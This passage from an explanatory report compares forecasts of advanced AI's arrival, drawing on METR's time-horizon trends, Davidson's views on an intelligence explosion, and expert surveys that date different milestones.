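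METR's researchers had access to internal data that no other outsiders have seen, but readers can't check their reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the acceleration. METR also acknowledged that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

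In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that the findings lead him to strongly expect AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that this would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster until they far exceed human ability. An explosion would require better AI to keep producing more progress even with a fixed supply of chips. The doubling in speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop this feedback almost immediately, but Davidson thinks the shortage could still stop it later.

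### What each forecast dates

Forecasts of AI's arrival differ by more than twenty years, partly because they date different events.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trend, from Astra's horizon | 50% success on 1,000-hour tasks, mostly in software | October 2027 to May 2029 |
| Ee and colleagues, March 2026 | HACCAs become feasible | 2028 to 2030 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI: better than top experts in most fields and running in millions of copies | Possibly within one to two years |
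| Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, autumn 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

Comparing Amodei's "one to two years" directly with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 exaggerates their disagreement. The institute's date is a median, while Amodei's figure is the early end of a range, because he was describing how soon powerful AI could come and allowed that it might take much longer.

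The institute's event is also much more demanding than state-level hacking. A single occupation that AI could not master would delay it, even if AI had long since matched the best state hackers. An expert who expects AGI (artificial general intelligence) in 2050 could therefore agree with Ee and colleagues about HACCAs. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May, before Astra's release, and has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

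The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts were too fast, at least for real work. According to Naam, one scenario published with AI 2027 had AI completing software tasks by about now that take people months. Even on METR's tidy tasks, Astra is far short of that, completing tasks that take people a working week. Kokotajlo has nevertheless returned to the project's original date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as writing that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all". It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It reports that even among the people most worried about these risks, the consensus is still that the extreme ones are more likely a few years away.

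Much of the remaining disagreement concerns judgement. In METR's November tests, agents had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't train a model to choose good research questions as easily as they train it to code. The earlier dates for powerful AI are plausible if coding skill eventually carries over to such choices. Otherwise, AI could reach a 1,000-hour software horizon on schedule and still be unable to plan a weapons programme.

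The fast and slow trends will soon give very different forecasts. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from Astra's 40 hours, the best model in December 2027 should have a horizon of about 720 hours. If it doubles every seven months, that model's horizon should be about 180 hours. To tell which trend is right, METR would need a far more precise measurement than it had for Opus 4.6, and enough people willing to spend weeks or months on each task.
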